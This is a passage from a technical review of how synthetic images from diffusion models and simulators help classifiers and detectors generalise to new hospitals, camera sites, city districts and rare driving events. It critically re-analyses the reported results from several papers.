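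That fits the skin experiment, but the X-ray generator was trained without any data from the second database, and the classifier still improved there. Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images are more typical examples of each disease and make the classifier less dependent on misleading cues. For instance, about half the cases of collapsed lung tissue in the training database also had fluid around the lungs, but a much smaller share did in the second database. The researchers reused the real combinations of diagnoses when generating images, so if the images weakened this link, they must have done so through their appearance rather than by changing how often the two conditions appeared together.

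A later study found a similar pattern. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* compared a classifier trained on real chest X-rays with one trained on 565,000 generated ones:

| Test data | Real X-rays (AUC) | Generated X-rays (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, the source database | 0.772 | 0.756 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 |
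| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 |

Training on generated images lowered the classifier's score on the source database and raised it on three of the four others. The difference on VinDr was not statistically significant. Perhaps the generator fails to reproduce some details peculiar to the source hospital, such as the texture of its scans, and a classifier trained without those details can't learn to rely on them. The number of images may also have mattered, since classifiers trained on generated images matched those trained on real ones on outside data only when there were at least 300,000 generated images. The study's mixed training set had 66,000 real images.

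Other results are less encouraging. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026), a classifier of 19 conditions reached a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each condition) of 0.72 when trained on real scans, but at most 0.47 when trained on the same number of generated scans. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports gains of about 2–4% in average AUC for some models when generated images supplement real ones. But one of its test sets is synthetic, which probably favours classifiers trained on synthetic images.

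*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that removing demographic shortcuts made classifiers fairer on familiar data, but that this fairness didn't carry over to new data. Ktena and colleagues' finding of smaller fairness gaps between men and women in new locations is therefore notable, and would be worth replicating at more hospitals.

A hospital also needs a way to tell whether the generated images helped. Kulynych and colleagues point out that people often turn to generated data because they have too little data from the target setting, which also leaves them with nothing to test the result on. They consider the approach workable when a hospital has, for example, hundreds of labelled images, enough for testing but not for training.

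*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) proposes generating the test images instead. A generator alters a real image to match a different scanner type or recorded sex while largely preserving the patient's anatomy, and the researchers check whether the classifier's performance changes. This can expose a weakness before the classifier is used on patients. But a generator trained without images from the new hospital's scanner can't produce a faithful test for that scanner.

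### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

Ecologists use motion-triggered cameras to monitor wildlife, and classifiers that identify the animals do much worse at camera sites they weren't trained on. *DataS^3* (2025) attributes this to differences in lighting, camera angle, background, vegetation, colour and how often each species appears. The usual test is iWildCam, whose 2020 version has 203,029 images from 323 cameras. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) explains that iWildCam keeps the training and test cameras separate, but argues that generalising to new places isn't quite what ecologists need, and instead studies how classifiers perform over time. *SatoyamaCT* (2026) points out that a classifier in the field also has to recognise when an animal belongs to a species it wasn't trained on.

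Liang, Bhardwaj and Zhou, in *Diffusion Curriculum* (2025), use generated images to help classify the hardest photographs, in which the animal may be blurred or partly hidden. They pick out the photographs for which an existing classifier gives the correct species a low probability. They then add noise to each one and use Stable Diffusion XL to remove it, guided by a prompt such as "a photo of a cheetah in the wild".

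A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how close the result stays to the photograph. If the full process has T steps, the generator starts from step

t = ⌊(1 − λ) · T⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With T = 1,000 and λ = 0.9, it starts from step 100 and returns something close to the original. With λ = 0 it has only the prompt to go on. Images with a low λ tend to show the animal clearly but look unlike camera-trap pictures. Those with a high λ look more realistic but are nearly as hard to recognise as the original. Liang and colleagues discard images that match the prompt poorly according to CLIP.

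The *curriculum* determines which λ to use at each stage of training. After each stage, the program measures how much the classifier's confidence in the correct species has risen on validation images at each value of λ. It then trains the classifier on images with the λ where confidence rose most.

The table gives macro F1 scores, which weight rare and common species equally, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the classifiers started from the same version of CLIP.

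| Training images | New cameras | Familiar cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 35.5 | 52.2 |
| Images from text alone in place of the hard photographs | 34.2 | 51.4 |
| ALIA, an earlier diffusion-based method | 36.9 | 52.6 |
| All values of λ at once | 36.5 | 53.4 |
| λ from low to high | 35.2 | 51.4 |
| λ chosen by progress | 38.2 | 54.3 |

The full method gained 2.7 points at new cameras, but only 1.3 points more than ALIA. Averaging the classifier's weights with those of the original CLIP raised the baseline by 0.9 points without any generated images. Generated images may have caused only part of the drop in the text-only run, because that run also left out the real versions of the hard photographs.

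The difference between familiar and new cameras fell only from 16.7 to 16.1 points. The classifier seems to have become better at recognising animals in general, with little improvement specific to unfamiliar places. This makes sense because the method uses no information about the new cameras, and its outside information comes from a generator trained on many clear pictures of animals. There is no oracle here either, but if we use the baseline's score at familiar cameras as a rough substitute, the method closed 16% of the gap.

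Choosing λ by progress doesn't always work. On the long-tailed ImageNet-LT dataset, it gave 16.8% accuracy on the rarest classes, compared with 23.6% for moving from low to high λ. Liang and colleagues explain that the rare classes had too few validation images to measure progress reliably.

### What the generator has to know about the target

The kind of conditioning that needs the least information uses only the class label, as in the X-ray experiment. It requires no knowledge of the new location, but the generator reproduces whatever usually accompanies the class in its training data. A generator given the label for collapsed lung tissue may well add fluid around the lungs, because the two often appeared together.

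Adding an attribute such as age gives more control if the training data include labelled examples. In the most skewed of Ktena and colleagues' age experiments, there were no labelled images of patients over 65, so the generator had little or no chance to learn what the label for an older patient meant. The researchers also warn that a generator may produce only one kind of image for a rare combination, or a wrong one, which could make the classifier confident in wrong predictions.

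*Beyond Objects* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BOB, a method for cases with only a few photographs of each class. If four of the five photographs of one aircraft model show it on a runway, a generator fine-tuned on them may learn that the runway is part of the aircraft. BOB therefore has a vision-language model describe the background and pose in every photograph, and adds these descriptions to the fine-tuning captions so that the generator can learn to separate the background and pose from the class.

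When generating, BOB draws the background and pose from the whole dataset, whatever the class. If x is the image, y the class and z the background and pose, an ordinary generator samples from

P(x | y) = Σ P(x | y, z) · P(z | y)

with the sum running over z, whereas BOB aims for

P(x | do(y)) = Σ P(x | y, z) · P(z)

The notation do(y), from causal inference, means setting the class without letting the surroundings change with it. If half of the photographs in the dataset show aircraft on runways, half of the generated images of each aircraft model will too.

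On a test with ten photographs of each aircraft model, accuracy was 68.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the more detailed captions alone lowered it to 65.9%. Drawing backgrounds and poses from the whole dataset, which breaks the link between class and surroundings, raised it to 70.1% without the captions and 73.8% with them.

A classifier could also have benefited from the vision-language model's knowledge of aircraft, so Yang, Wu and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was much better at naming aircraft models, but the results didn't improve. With five photographs per aircraft model, a CLIP classifier reached 57.4% accuracy with BOB, 50.0% with the best earlier method and 44.4% with no generated images. Ten real photographs per aircraft model gave 55.7%. BOB made no difference on cats and dogs, which CLIP already recognised 93% of the time.

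BOB needs no information about the target, but it can only recombine backgrounds that are already in the dataset. The researchers tested it on scarce classes and didn't try a new location. BOB also relies on the generator to preserve the class while everything else changes. For example, a Boeing 747-400 differs from a 747-300 in having winglets and slightly longer wings. If the generator omits the winglets when it draws the aircraft from a new angle, the label becomes wrong.

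**Naming the new setting in text.** When someone knows how the target differs, they can describe it in a prompt, as with the descriptions of Boston in CityGen. But words may not be precise enough to convey details such as a camera's height or the grain of its night-time images. In Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' tests on unseen combinations of animal and setting, prompts helped only when the generator also received a real photograph.

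The generator must also have learned what the words in a request refer to. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) uses a generator whose training scans contained no vascular stents, the small tubes that hold blood vessels open. It has no basis for drawing a stent, however clear the request. The paper instead examines whether the generator's uncertainty can flag scans that contain stents.

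**Showing the generator a few target images.** Differences that are hard to describe may still be easy to show. Wang, Chung and colleagues, in *Domain Gap Embeddings for Generative Dataset Augmentation*, use CLIP to turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. They average the embeddings of a few target images and subtract the average for some source images:

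d = average(target embeddings) − average(source embeddings)

The result is a direction d in embedding space that represents the difference between the two sets. To make a new training image, the method adds C · d and a little random noise to a source image's embedding, where C sets the strength of the change. It then passes the result to Stable UnCLIP, a generator that accepts CLIP embeddings. The method can also supply an outline of the source image to keep its shapes intact.

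In one test, a classifier learned to tell men from women using only images of men with glasses and women without. Its accuracy on men without glasses and women with them was 38%, worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned to look for glasses. The method raised accuracy to 67.2%, using ten source and ten target images per class to find the directions. Duplicating and randomly distorting the available target photographs gave 62.4%.

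The other tests are closer to a new habitat. For land-use classification in the Americas, Wang and colleagues used 64 satellite images from 2002–12 and 64 from 2016–17 to find the direction. Accuracy on the newer images rose from 64.7% to 78.9%. Random distortions raised it to 70.5%, so about 40% of the gain didn't require a generator. When a classifier trained on photographs was tested on paintings, the method raised accuracy from 34.6% to 44.0%. It added only 0.5 to 2.9 points to methods that already trained on unlabelled paintings.

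The direction can also contain differences that have nothing to do with style. Suppose the American skin photographs show 10% cancer and 90% acne, while the Australian ones show 60% cancer and 40% acne. Suppose too that an embedding is simply the sum of a part for the disease and a part for the location. The direction is then

d = (Australia − US) + 0.5 · (cancer − acne)

With C = 1.3, a value Wang and colleagues used for paintings, an American acne photograph moves 65% of the way from acne to cancer but keeps the label "acne". Comparing images within each class, as in the test with glasses, avoids this error but requires labels for the target images. The problem could easily arise in practice, since Ktena and colleagues' Australian data contained far more cancer than their American data.

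A small sample can also distort the direction. The average of ten embeddings has a standard error of about a third of the spread between individual images. If most of the ten people happen to have beards, for example, the method may add beards. Too large a value of C also causes errors, such as one generated face that wore two pairs of glasses at C = 2.

Wang and colleagues note that the method depends on CLIP being able to represent the difference and Stable UnCLIP being able to show it in an image. They expect the method to work poorly on X-rays, so a hospital would probably need an encoder and a generator trained on medical scans.

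## Detecting vehicles in a city district the detector has not seen

A *digital twin*, a simulated copy of a real place, can specify where every lane and building is, while a prompt or a few photographs can describe a new place only roughly. Lim and colleagues used digital twins of two Korean city districts, Sangam and Pangyo, to generate training images for vehicle detectors. Trained only on generated images, one detector reached 93% of the oracle's score and another reached 89%, but the second did worse than the same detector trained on real recordings from other districts.

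The method relies on *paired simulation*, in which the researchers re-create real drives in the simulator so that each real image has a matching rendering. They train a generator on these pairs to turn renderings into realistic images. They can then simulate new drives and translate those renderings too. Labeling the new drives takes almost no effort because the simulator records each vehicle's position.

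### Re-creating a real drive

The real drives come from AI-Hub, a collection of Korean daytime driving recorded with five cameras and a laser scanner. Its labels include a 3D box around each vehicle. A program plots each clip's satellite-positioning track on the twin's map and keeps the clip only if every frame lies inside one of the two districts. This left 134 clips (about 24,000 frames) for training and 34 clips for testing.

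The program then replaces each labelled car, bus or truck with a model from the simulator's library. It finds the five models closest in size and picks the one that looks most like the photographed vehicle, according to an image encoder. A laser scanner often captures only part of a vehicle, so the program uses the largest length, width and height recorded while the vehicle was in view. It lines up the replacement with the original at the corner nearest the scanner, the only corner the scanner measured directly.

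AI-Hub doesn't record where the scanner sits on the car. The program therefore searches for the position and angle, T, that best align the real and simulated vehicles:

T̂ = argmin over T of (1/|M|) Σ ‖c_real − c_sim(T)‖²

Here M is the set of matched vehicles, and the sum runs over the eight corners of each one. The program corrects the height and tilt by comparing the road surface in the real and simulated scans. It then averages the results over all clips recorded with the same sensor arrangement.

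The match is still imperfect, with corresponding corners 57 cm apart on average. In the camera image, the shared area of the real and simulated boxes is about 60% of their combined area, the same as for a box and a copy shifted sideways by a quarter of its width. Part of the error arises because the library doesn't contain every vehicle on Korean roads. *Dreamland* (2025) also found mismatched images in earlier paired driving data, and built about 60,000 more closely aligned samples.

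### Turning renderings into realistic images

The simulator renders each scene in colour, as a depth map (the distance to each point) and as a semantic map (the kind of object at each point). A pretrained diffusion model has to learn to follow these renderings without losing what it learned about photographs in pretraining.

Lim and colleagues used *ControlNet*, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed for this purpose. It freezes the original network and adds a trainable copy of part of it. If a frozen block with weights Θ turns an input x into F(x; Θ), the combined block computes

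y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c) )

where c is the condition, such as a depth map, and Θ_c are the weights of the copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the added term is zero and the generator works exactly as before. These layers can still learn. The output of a layer w · h changes with w at the rate h, which usually isn't zero even when w is. Training moves Z₂ away from zero first, and the copy and Z₁ then start to learn as well.

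Because the original weights never change, a small dataset can't damage what the generator learned from billions of images. Zhang and colleagues report that training works with fewer than 50,000 examples. The generator starts following the condition abruptly, usually within 10,000 training steps.

Lim and colleagues train one ControlNet branch for each kind of rendering and add their outputs together. They also change the loss, because a distant car covers so little of the image that it barely affects the average error. With N locations in the image, N_v of them on vehicles, the loss is

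(1/N) Σ ‖ε̂ − ε‖² + (λ/N_v) Σ w · ‖ε̂ − ε‖²

The first sum covers the whole image, and the second covers only the vehicles, weighted by a factor w that grows with distance. Suppose the image has 10,000 locations, 1,000 of them on vehicles, and a distant car covers 10 locations with w = 0.8. With λ = 0.3, the car's total weight in the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.0034. The total weight of a nearby bus that covers 500 locations with w = 0.05 rises by only 15%.

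In a second stage of training, the branches for neighbouring cameras exchange information. This helps a bus that spans two camera views look the same in both.

### Why pairs help

An *unpaired* translator is trained on a set of renderings and a separate set of photographs, with no information about which rendering matches which photograph. It is typically a GAN, so its output only has to pass for real photographs. Suppose that in each set, half the images show a bus and half show an empty road. A translator that turns every bus into an empty road and vice versa matches the photographs as a group just as well as a correct one. With ten equally common scenes, 10! (about 3.6 million) one-to-one translations match the photographs as a group, and only one of them is correct.

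Unpaired methods therefore need extra rules to preserve the content. CycleGAN requires that a second network can turn the translated image back into the original rendering. A translator that swaps buses and empty roads also passes this test, because the second network can swap them back. CUT requires each patch of the output to resemble the same patch of the input more than it resembles other patches. *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (2026) adds a similar rule based on object outlines, for a robot's camera.

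With pairs, the swap immediately produces a large error, because the rendering of a bus comes with a photograph of a bus. Catching the swap is especially important for training data, because it leaves a "bus" label on an empty road.

Exact pairs are hard to make for real streets, so Zhang (2023), in *AptSim2Real*, tried approximate ones. The training set had about 100,000 street photographs from San Francisco. For each one, a simulator rendered a scene with similar vehicles, lighting and camera position, but with an invented background. A network S summarises the style of an image as a list of numbers, and the generator receives the rendering x along with the difference

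Δs = S(y) − S(x)

where y is the matching photograph. If both images show roughly the same things, the subtraction cancels the content and leaves mainly the difference in realism. In an unpaired example, Δs might also reflect a truck that appears in only one of the images.

Zhang trained two kinds of translator with and without the pairing and measured FID, for which lower is better:

| Translator | Unpaired | Approximately paired |
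|---|---|---|
| CUT | 23.3 | 19.1 |
| AptSim2Real | 19.5 | 17.6 |

The untranslated renderings scored 23.4, and two sets of real photographs scored 6.6 when compared with each other. Pairing therefore helped both translators, but most of the difference from real photographs remained. Zhang didn't train a detector on the images, so it's unclear whether pairing made them better training data.

In Lim and colleagues' comparison, FID was 101.3 for raw renderings, 85.1 for the best unpaired translator and 12.7 for the full paired method. These figures overstate the effect of pairing, because the unpaired translators were GANs and the paired method used a diffusion model pretrained on a huge number of images.

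*A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a small test of driving with translated images. In the simulator, a simple network trained on 2,559 pairs reduced a miniature car's average distance from its route from 28.0 to 13.1 cm. It did better than both an unpaired translator and another paired one, so pairing wasn't the only thing that mattered.

### Translated and untranslated renderings

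To test whether translation was necessary, Lim and colleagues trained a detector called FCOS3D on the re-created clips alone. It scored 6.86 mAP on real images when trained on raw renderings and 33.94 when trained on translated renderings of the same scenes. Training on the real images of those scenes gave 37.59, so translation closed 88% of the gap in scores between raw renderings and real images. The test set for these scores included other places as well as the two target districts.

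They also replaced real frames with translated ones, keeping the total constant. The score fell from 37.59 to 36.13 with half the frames replaced and to 34.30 with 90% replaced. They didn't train on the remaining real frames alone, so it's unclear how much the translated frames contributed to either score.

When they added the translated copies to all of the real frames, the score rose from 37.59 to 38.60. They halved the number of passes through the data, so longer training can't explain the gain. The copies show the same vehicles in the same places, but with different colours, textures and lighting.

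### How much of the gap the images closed

In the main experiment, Lim and colleagues tested two other detectors, DETR3D and PETR, on real recordings from the two target districts. Both detectors combine the views from several cameras. The baseline is trained on real recordings from elsewhere in Korea, and the oracle is trained on the 134 real clips from the target districts. "Re-created clips" are translated renderings of those 134 clips. "New drives" are translated renderings of 241 simulated drives with no real counterpart.

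| Training data | Frames | DETR3D (mAP) | Share of the gap closed | PETR (mAP) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, other districts (baseline) | 47,000 | 39.98 | 0% | 50.59 | 0% |
| New drives | 28,000 | 29.39 | −120% | 34.41 | −349% |
| Re-created clips + new drives | 52,000 | 45.50 | 62% | 49.07 | −33% |
| Re-created clips + new drives + real, other districts | 99,000 | 51.02 | 125% | 55.79 | 112% |
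| Real, target districts (oracle) | 24,000 | 48.83 | 100% | 55.23 | 100% |

Synthetic data alone closed 62% of the gap for DETR3D but left PETR 1.52 points below the baseline. Lim and colleagues report PETR's score as 89% of the oracle's and call it comparable to the baseline, but the baseline had reached 92%. The generated images were less necessary for PETR because it transferred better from the other districts.

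For vehicles within 15 metres, both detectors did worse when trained on synthetic data alone than on real data from other districts, perhaps because flaws in a generated vehicle are easier to see up close. DETR3D's improvement came entirely from vehicles farther away. Between 30 and 50 metres, its score rose from 23.56 to 27.45 with synthetic data alone and to 33.55 with the mixture, compared with 29.86 for the oracle.

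The mixture of synthetic and out-of-district data beat the oracle for both detectors. With PETR, the lead was only 0.56 points, which could be chance. On a broader score that also counts errors in a vehicle's size, direction and speed, the mixture closed 126% of the gap to the oracle for DETR3D and 95% for PETR.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. In another test in the paper, detectors trained on the real target clips scored 53.4 (DETR3D) and 60.4 (PETR) on what appears to be the same test set. These scores are about five points higher than the oracles in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the higher scores are the right oracles and the other scores stay the same, the mixture closed 82% of the gap for DETR3D and 53% for PETR. However, the other scores might also have risen under the settings that produced the higher ones.

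### What the generator had already seen

As Lim and colleagues say, the detector reached 93% of the oracle's score without training on target images, but the generator learned from the same 134 real clips that trained the oracle. The re-created clips also copy real vehicles' positions from those clips' annotations. Anyone who could make this synthetic data could therefore have trained a detector directly on the real clips and scored 3.33 points higher with DETR3D and 6.16 points higher with PETR.

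The new drives need no further recording or labelling, so the method can save money, but only if they are useful. A detector trained only on them did far worse than the baseline, although they contained more frames than the oracle's training set of real ones. One possible reason is that the simulated traffic was unlike real Korean traffic. Another is that the generator was worse at translating scenes it hadn't trained on.

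Some evidence of how the generator handles unfamiliar scenes comes from Lim and colleagues, who gave images of the 34 test clips to detectors trained on real images. DETR3D scored 30.8 on raw renderings, 37.0 on translated ones and 53.4 on the real images, so translation closed only 27% of the gap. For PETR it closed 15%. Part of the remaining difference comes from misaligned vehicles, which translation can't correct, so these figures don't isolate the generator's mistakes.

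The paper also doesn't report scores for DETR3D and PETR with the re-created clips alone, so we can't tell how much the new drives contributed to the 45.50 and 49.07. A team deciding whether to simulate more drives would need that comparison most.

In Pangyo, only about 53% of the new drives followed routes separate from the real recordings, so nearly half shared some streets with the generator's training data. A stricter test would train the generator on one district and use it to translate drives in the other. Farley, Zand and Greenspan (2023) made a similar comparison for pedestrian detection in *Diffusion Dataset Generation*, training one generator on images from the benchmark used for testing and another on street scenes from a different dataset.

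### Where the mixture's advantage comes from

The mixture had about four times as many frames as the oracle's training set, and nearly half of them were real recordings from other districts. A control would be to train a detector on the oracle's frames plus those recordings, 71,000 real frames in total. If that detector scored about 51 with DETR3D, the generated images would have added nothing beyond what the real target clips provided. Lim and colleagues had both sets of recordings but don't report this result.

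Longer training could also have contributed. If each detector made the same number of passes through its data, the one trained on the mixture received about four times as many updates as the oracle. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that longer training can improve a detector substantially. On nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, doubling the passes through the real data raised a detector from 34.5 to 38.4 mAP. Five earlier methods that added generated images scored between 35.4 and 38.1 with the same doubled training. Zeng and colleagues' own method, which inserts new 3D objects into existing scenes, reached 38.7, only 0.3 points above real data alone.

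The baseline had twice as many frames as the oracle, so with equal amounts of data it would probably have scored lower and the gap would have been wider.

The shift in this test was also fairly mild. The baseline's recordings include other parts of Seoul, which contains Sangam, and of Seongnam, which contains Pangyo. All the recordings come from one dataset, with five cameras and the same labelling rules. Detectors can fail almost completely when the cameras change too. *CoIn3D* (2026) reports that mAP fell to nearly zero for a detector moved between nuScenes and Waymo, another driving dataset, because the two datasets' camera arrangements are so different.

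### Generating images without target recordings

The digital twin is useful outside information even without the real clips. In *MORDA*, Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used twins of a Korean highway and three urban areas but no sensor data from Korea. They copied the cameras and labelling rules of nuScenes into the simulator and added the untranslated renderings to the real nuScenes recordings. On real Korean roads, a camera-based 2D detector rose from 13.35 to 19.7 mAP, and a laser-based 3D detector rose from 12.74 to 14.88. Scores on nuScenes didn't fall. Without an oracle, the share of the gap closed is unknown.

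This result suggests another comparison for the later experiment. Raw renderings make very poor training data alone, but they may work much better alongside real images, from which a detector can learn what real vehicles look like. Adding raw renderings of the target districts to the out-of-district recordings would show how much translation still helps in that case. It would also remove the need for target recordings.

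*SimGen* (Zhou, Simon and colleagues, 2024) takes more of its outside information from the web. Its simulator has few 3D models and lacks realistic backgrounds, so a diffusion model first makes the simulator's depth and semantic maps more realistic. This model, trained only on real scenes, adds noise to the simulated maps and then removes it. A second diffusion model then produces the image. When the system uses extra renderings from the simulator, it masks their backgrounds, and the generator fills in made-up buildings. Lim and colleagues instead use real building shapes from digital twins, but they don't test how much the buildings help a detector.

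SimGen learned partly from 120 hours of driving videos on YouTube. Adding its images to nuScenes raised a detector's average precision for cars from 47.0 to 49.1, with the same number of training steps. A version of SimGen that learned only from nuScenes reached 48.3, so the web videos contributed 0.8 of the 2.1 points. But Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on nuScenes itself, so the result doesn't show whether the images help in an unfamiliar city.

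More recent systems avoid matching simulated scenes with real ones. In *DriveCtrl*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate a video from a depth map and take its visual style from an unrelated real photograph. The generator they started with normally treats that photograph as the first frame of the video, so they assigned photographs to videos at random during training to stop it from copying the photograph's layout. Their method makes it easy to imitate a new city from unlabelled photographs, but a depth map doesn't show building colours or road markings.

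*Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a general-purpose translation model to simulated warehouses and other indoor spaces, then tests detectors on hidden test recordings from real warehouses. This is closer to the situation of a team that has a simulator but no recordings of the place where it will use its detector.

Lim and colleagues also edited one re-created clip so that a car overtakes and then stops, but they didn't train a detector on the edited clip.

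## Rare road events for driving models

A digital twin can reproduce a district's streets, but not the unusual events that happen there. Footage of such events often comes from a single dashboard camera, while many driving models take input from several synchronised cameras at known positions. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing side and rear views, so the rare event in the front view is real and only the other views are synthetic.

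### Filling in the missing cameras

The method first works out how the car moved. A ready-made model, MapAnything, estimates the camera's position and angle in each frame, and a filter smooths these estimates by running forwards and then backwards through the clip. Smoothing left the average position error unchanged but cut jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 94%.

A video diffusion model then generates five views: left, right and three to the rear. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200,000 short clips, mostly from an NVIDIA collection of multi-camera drives. To tell the generator where each part of an image is looking, they describe the line of sight by six numbers,

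r = (d, o × d)

where o is the camera's position and d is the direction of sight. Any other point on the line can be written o + s·d, and (o + s·d) × d = o × d. Two cameras looking along the same line therefore get the same six numbers, which makes it easier to keep their images consistent.

The generator also receives pixels from the front view, moved to where another camera would see them. If u is a pixel in the front view and z its estimated depth, the new position is

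u′ ∝ K′ · T · K⁻¹ · u · z

Here K and K′ describe the lenses of the two cameras, and T converts positions relative to the first camera into positions relative to the second. The rear cameras' views don't overlap with the front camera's, so for them the method uses earlier front frames, from before the car passed what is now behind it. This approach is limited because the rear cameras can see surfaces that the front camera didn't, such as the far side of a parked lorry.

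The generator makes the views in order, so that each can draw on its neighbours. On new scenes, 82% of the matching points that a program found between generated views fitted the cameras' geometry, compared with 19% for the best earlier method. But consistent views can still be wrong. Pixels in the generated left view typically differed from those in the real one by about 22% of the full brightness range. If a driver braked for a cyclist visible only from the side, the generated view would probably omit the cyclist, but the training example would still include the braking.

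### How much the generated views helped

Liu and colleagues used the clips to fine-tune Alpamayo-R1, a model that takes camera images and plans the car's path. The model uses the front view, an enlarged crop of that view, and the left and right views, so the generated rear views were not used directly. They tested it in AlpaSim, a simulator built from 3D reconstructions of real drives. AlpaSim redraws the camera views after every action, so small mistakes can build up as they would on a road.

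The scores below are AlpaSim's, for which higher is better. The collision counts are inferred from the reported percentages.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Average score | Collisions | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 10 of 17 | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.683 |
| 10,000 ordinary trajectories | 0.716 | 2 of 18 | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.936 |
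| Ordinary + NVIDIA rare events, real views | 0.764 | 0 of 18 | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary + NVIDIA rare events, generated views | 0.748 | 0 of 18 | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.717 | 0.935 |
| Ordinary + NVIDIA and Waymo rare events, real views | 0.736 | 1 of 18 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.958 |
| Ordinary + NVIDIA and Waymo rare events, generated views | 0.748 | 1 of 18 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.950 |

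The paper reports that the score rose from 0.534 to 0.748 with generated NVIDIA views, but about 85% of that rise required no rare events. All five fine-tuned models trained on the 10,000 ordinary trajectories, and training on those alone raised the score to 0.716. Perhaps the ordinary data mainly got the model used to the cameras and motion estimates in this setup.

The proper baseline is 0.716, and the oracle is the model that trained on the real side views of the same NVIDIA events, at 0.764. The generated views closed

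(0.748 − 0.716) / (0.764 − 0.716) = 67%

of the gap. With the original model as the baseline, the share would be 93%, which mostly reflects the benefit of ordinary data.

Even the 67% comes entirely from complex intersections, where the generated views did slightly better than the real ones. For cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, the model trained with generated views scored lower than the one trained on ordinary data alone.

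The test also seems to have been very small. Liu and colleagues say they ran 53 events twice each, but 106 runs can't produce the reported collision rates of 5.6% and 11.1%, which fit one and two collisions in 18 cases. The category results fit 8, 2, 6 and 2 cases, and weighting the category scores by these numbers reproduces the averages almost exactly. The original model's results fit 17 cases, as if one run were missing. If each case is a single run, the table may cover only nine events, with one event for cyclists and one for work zones.

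With so few cases, the generated views' total advantage over ordinary data is only about 0.6 points, and a single run changing from bad to good could account for it. The collision rates are no more reliable, because a model that collides 11% of the time would still have a 12% chance of completing 18 runs without a collision.

Adding rare events from the Waymo dataset lowered the score when the views were real and left it unchanged when they were generated. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results at intersections to what the Waymo clips contain. The NVIDIA rare events include 671 examples of cones or closures overriding the lane markings, compared with 52 in the Waymo clips, and 62 examples of a person directing traffic, compared with none. The explanation is plausible, but the drop at intersections amounts to one extra collision in eight.

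Both sources come from professional recording projects. Liu and colleagues also converted consumer dashcam videos, the most plentiful source, but show only example images. Testing whether a driving model learns from the converted dashcam videos would better show whether the method can fulfill its main promise.

### Editing a recorded drive into an accident

When nobody has filmed a rare road event, developers have to create the footage. For Cosmos 3, its video world model, NVIDIA fills gaps in real driving video with scenes authored in a simulator. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a real recording and lets a user change how the vehicles in it move.

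One method combines the laser scans from a whole recording into a single coloured 3D point cloud. A model fine-tuned on computer-designed car shapes fills in the sides of vehicles that the scanner missed. A user can then make a car spin on the spot or roll over. Projecting the edited points into the camera view gives a rough image with black patches, and a video diffusion model turns a sequence of these images into realistic footage.

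That model learned from rough images paired with real video of the same drives. There is no real video of the edited version, and the vehicles came out distorted when their movements were unusual. Zhang and colleagues therefore used *reinforcement learning*, in which the generator makes several attempts and training favours the ones with higher rewards. They chose 20 unusual conditions and generated 16 videos for each. A preference model compared the same vehicle in every pair of videos. For one vehicle in one frame, the reward for video i is

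Rᵢ = (1/15) · (number of other videos that it beats)

where a win requires the preference model to be at least 85% confident. A video that beats 12 of the other 15 gets 0.8. Averaging over vehicles and frames, with more weight on larger vehicles, gives the video's reward r. Training then minimises

r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

Here v is the denoising direction that leads to the video. Reducing the first error moves the generator toward that video, and reducing the second moves it away.

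To train the preference model, the researchers needed examples of better and worse generated vehicles. They generated the same recorded drive with a rough guiding image for every frame, every second frame or every fourth. Sparser guidance produced worse vehicles, so nobody had to label the pairs. On held-out pairs, the preference model picked the better image 95% of the time.

However, these examples came from ordinary driving. The preference model learned what a well-rendered car looks like, but it may not reliably score how the underside of a car looks during a rollover. It also doesn't score the motion, whose realism depends on the user. The preference score rose steadily during training, but this is weak evidence of improvement because training optimized for the same model's scores.

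In a separate test with the camera shifted up to 4 metres sideways, FID was 52.0, compared with 66.9 for the best earlier method. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a detector or driving model on the videos, so the benefit for a downstream model remains unknown. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, warn that better-looking video doesn't necessarily lead to safer driving.

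### Learning a rare vehicle from a few clips

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found fewer than five clips of trucks carrying large trees in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. From behind, these trucks look like a mass of branches, and the paper's detector, trained on 50,000 ordinary clips, found 1.0% of those in a test set.

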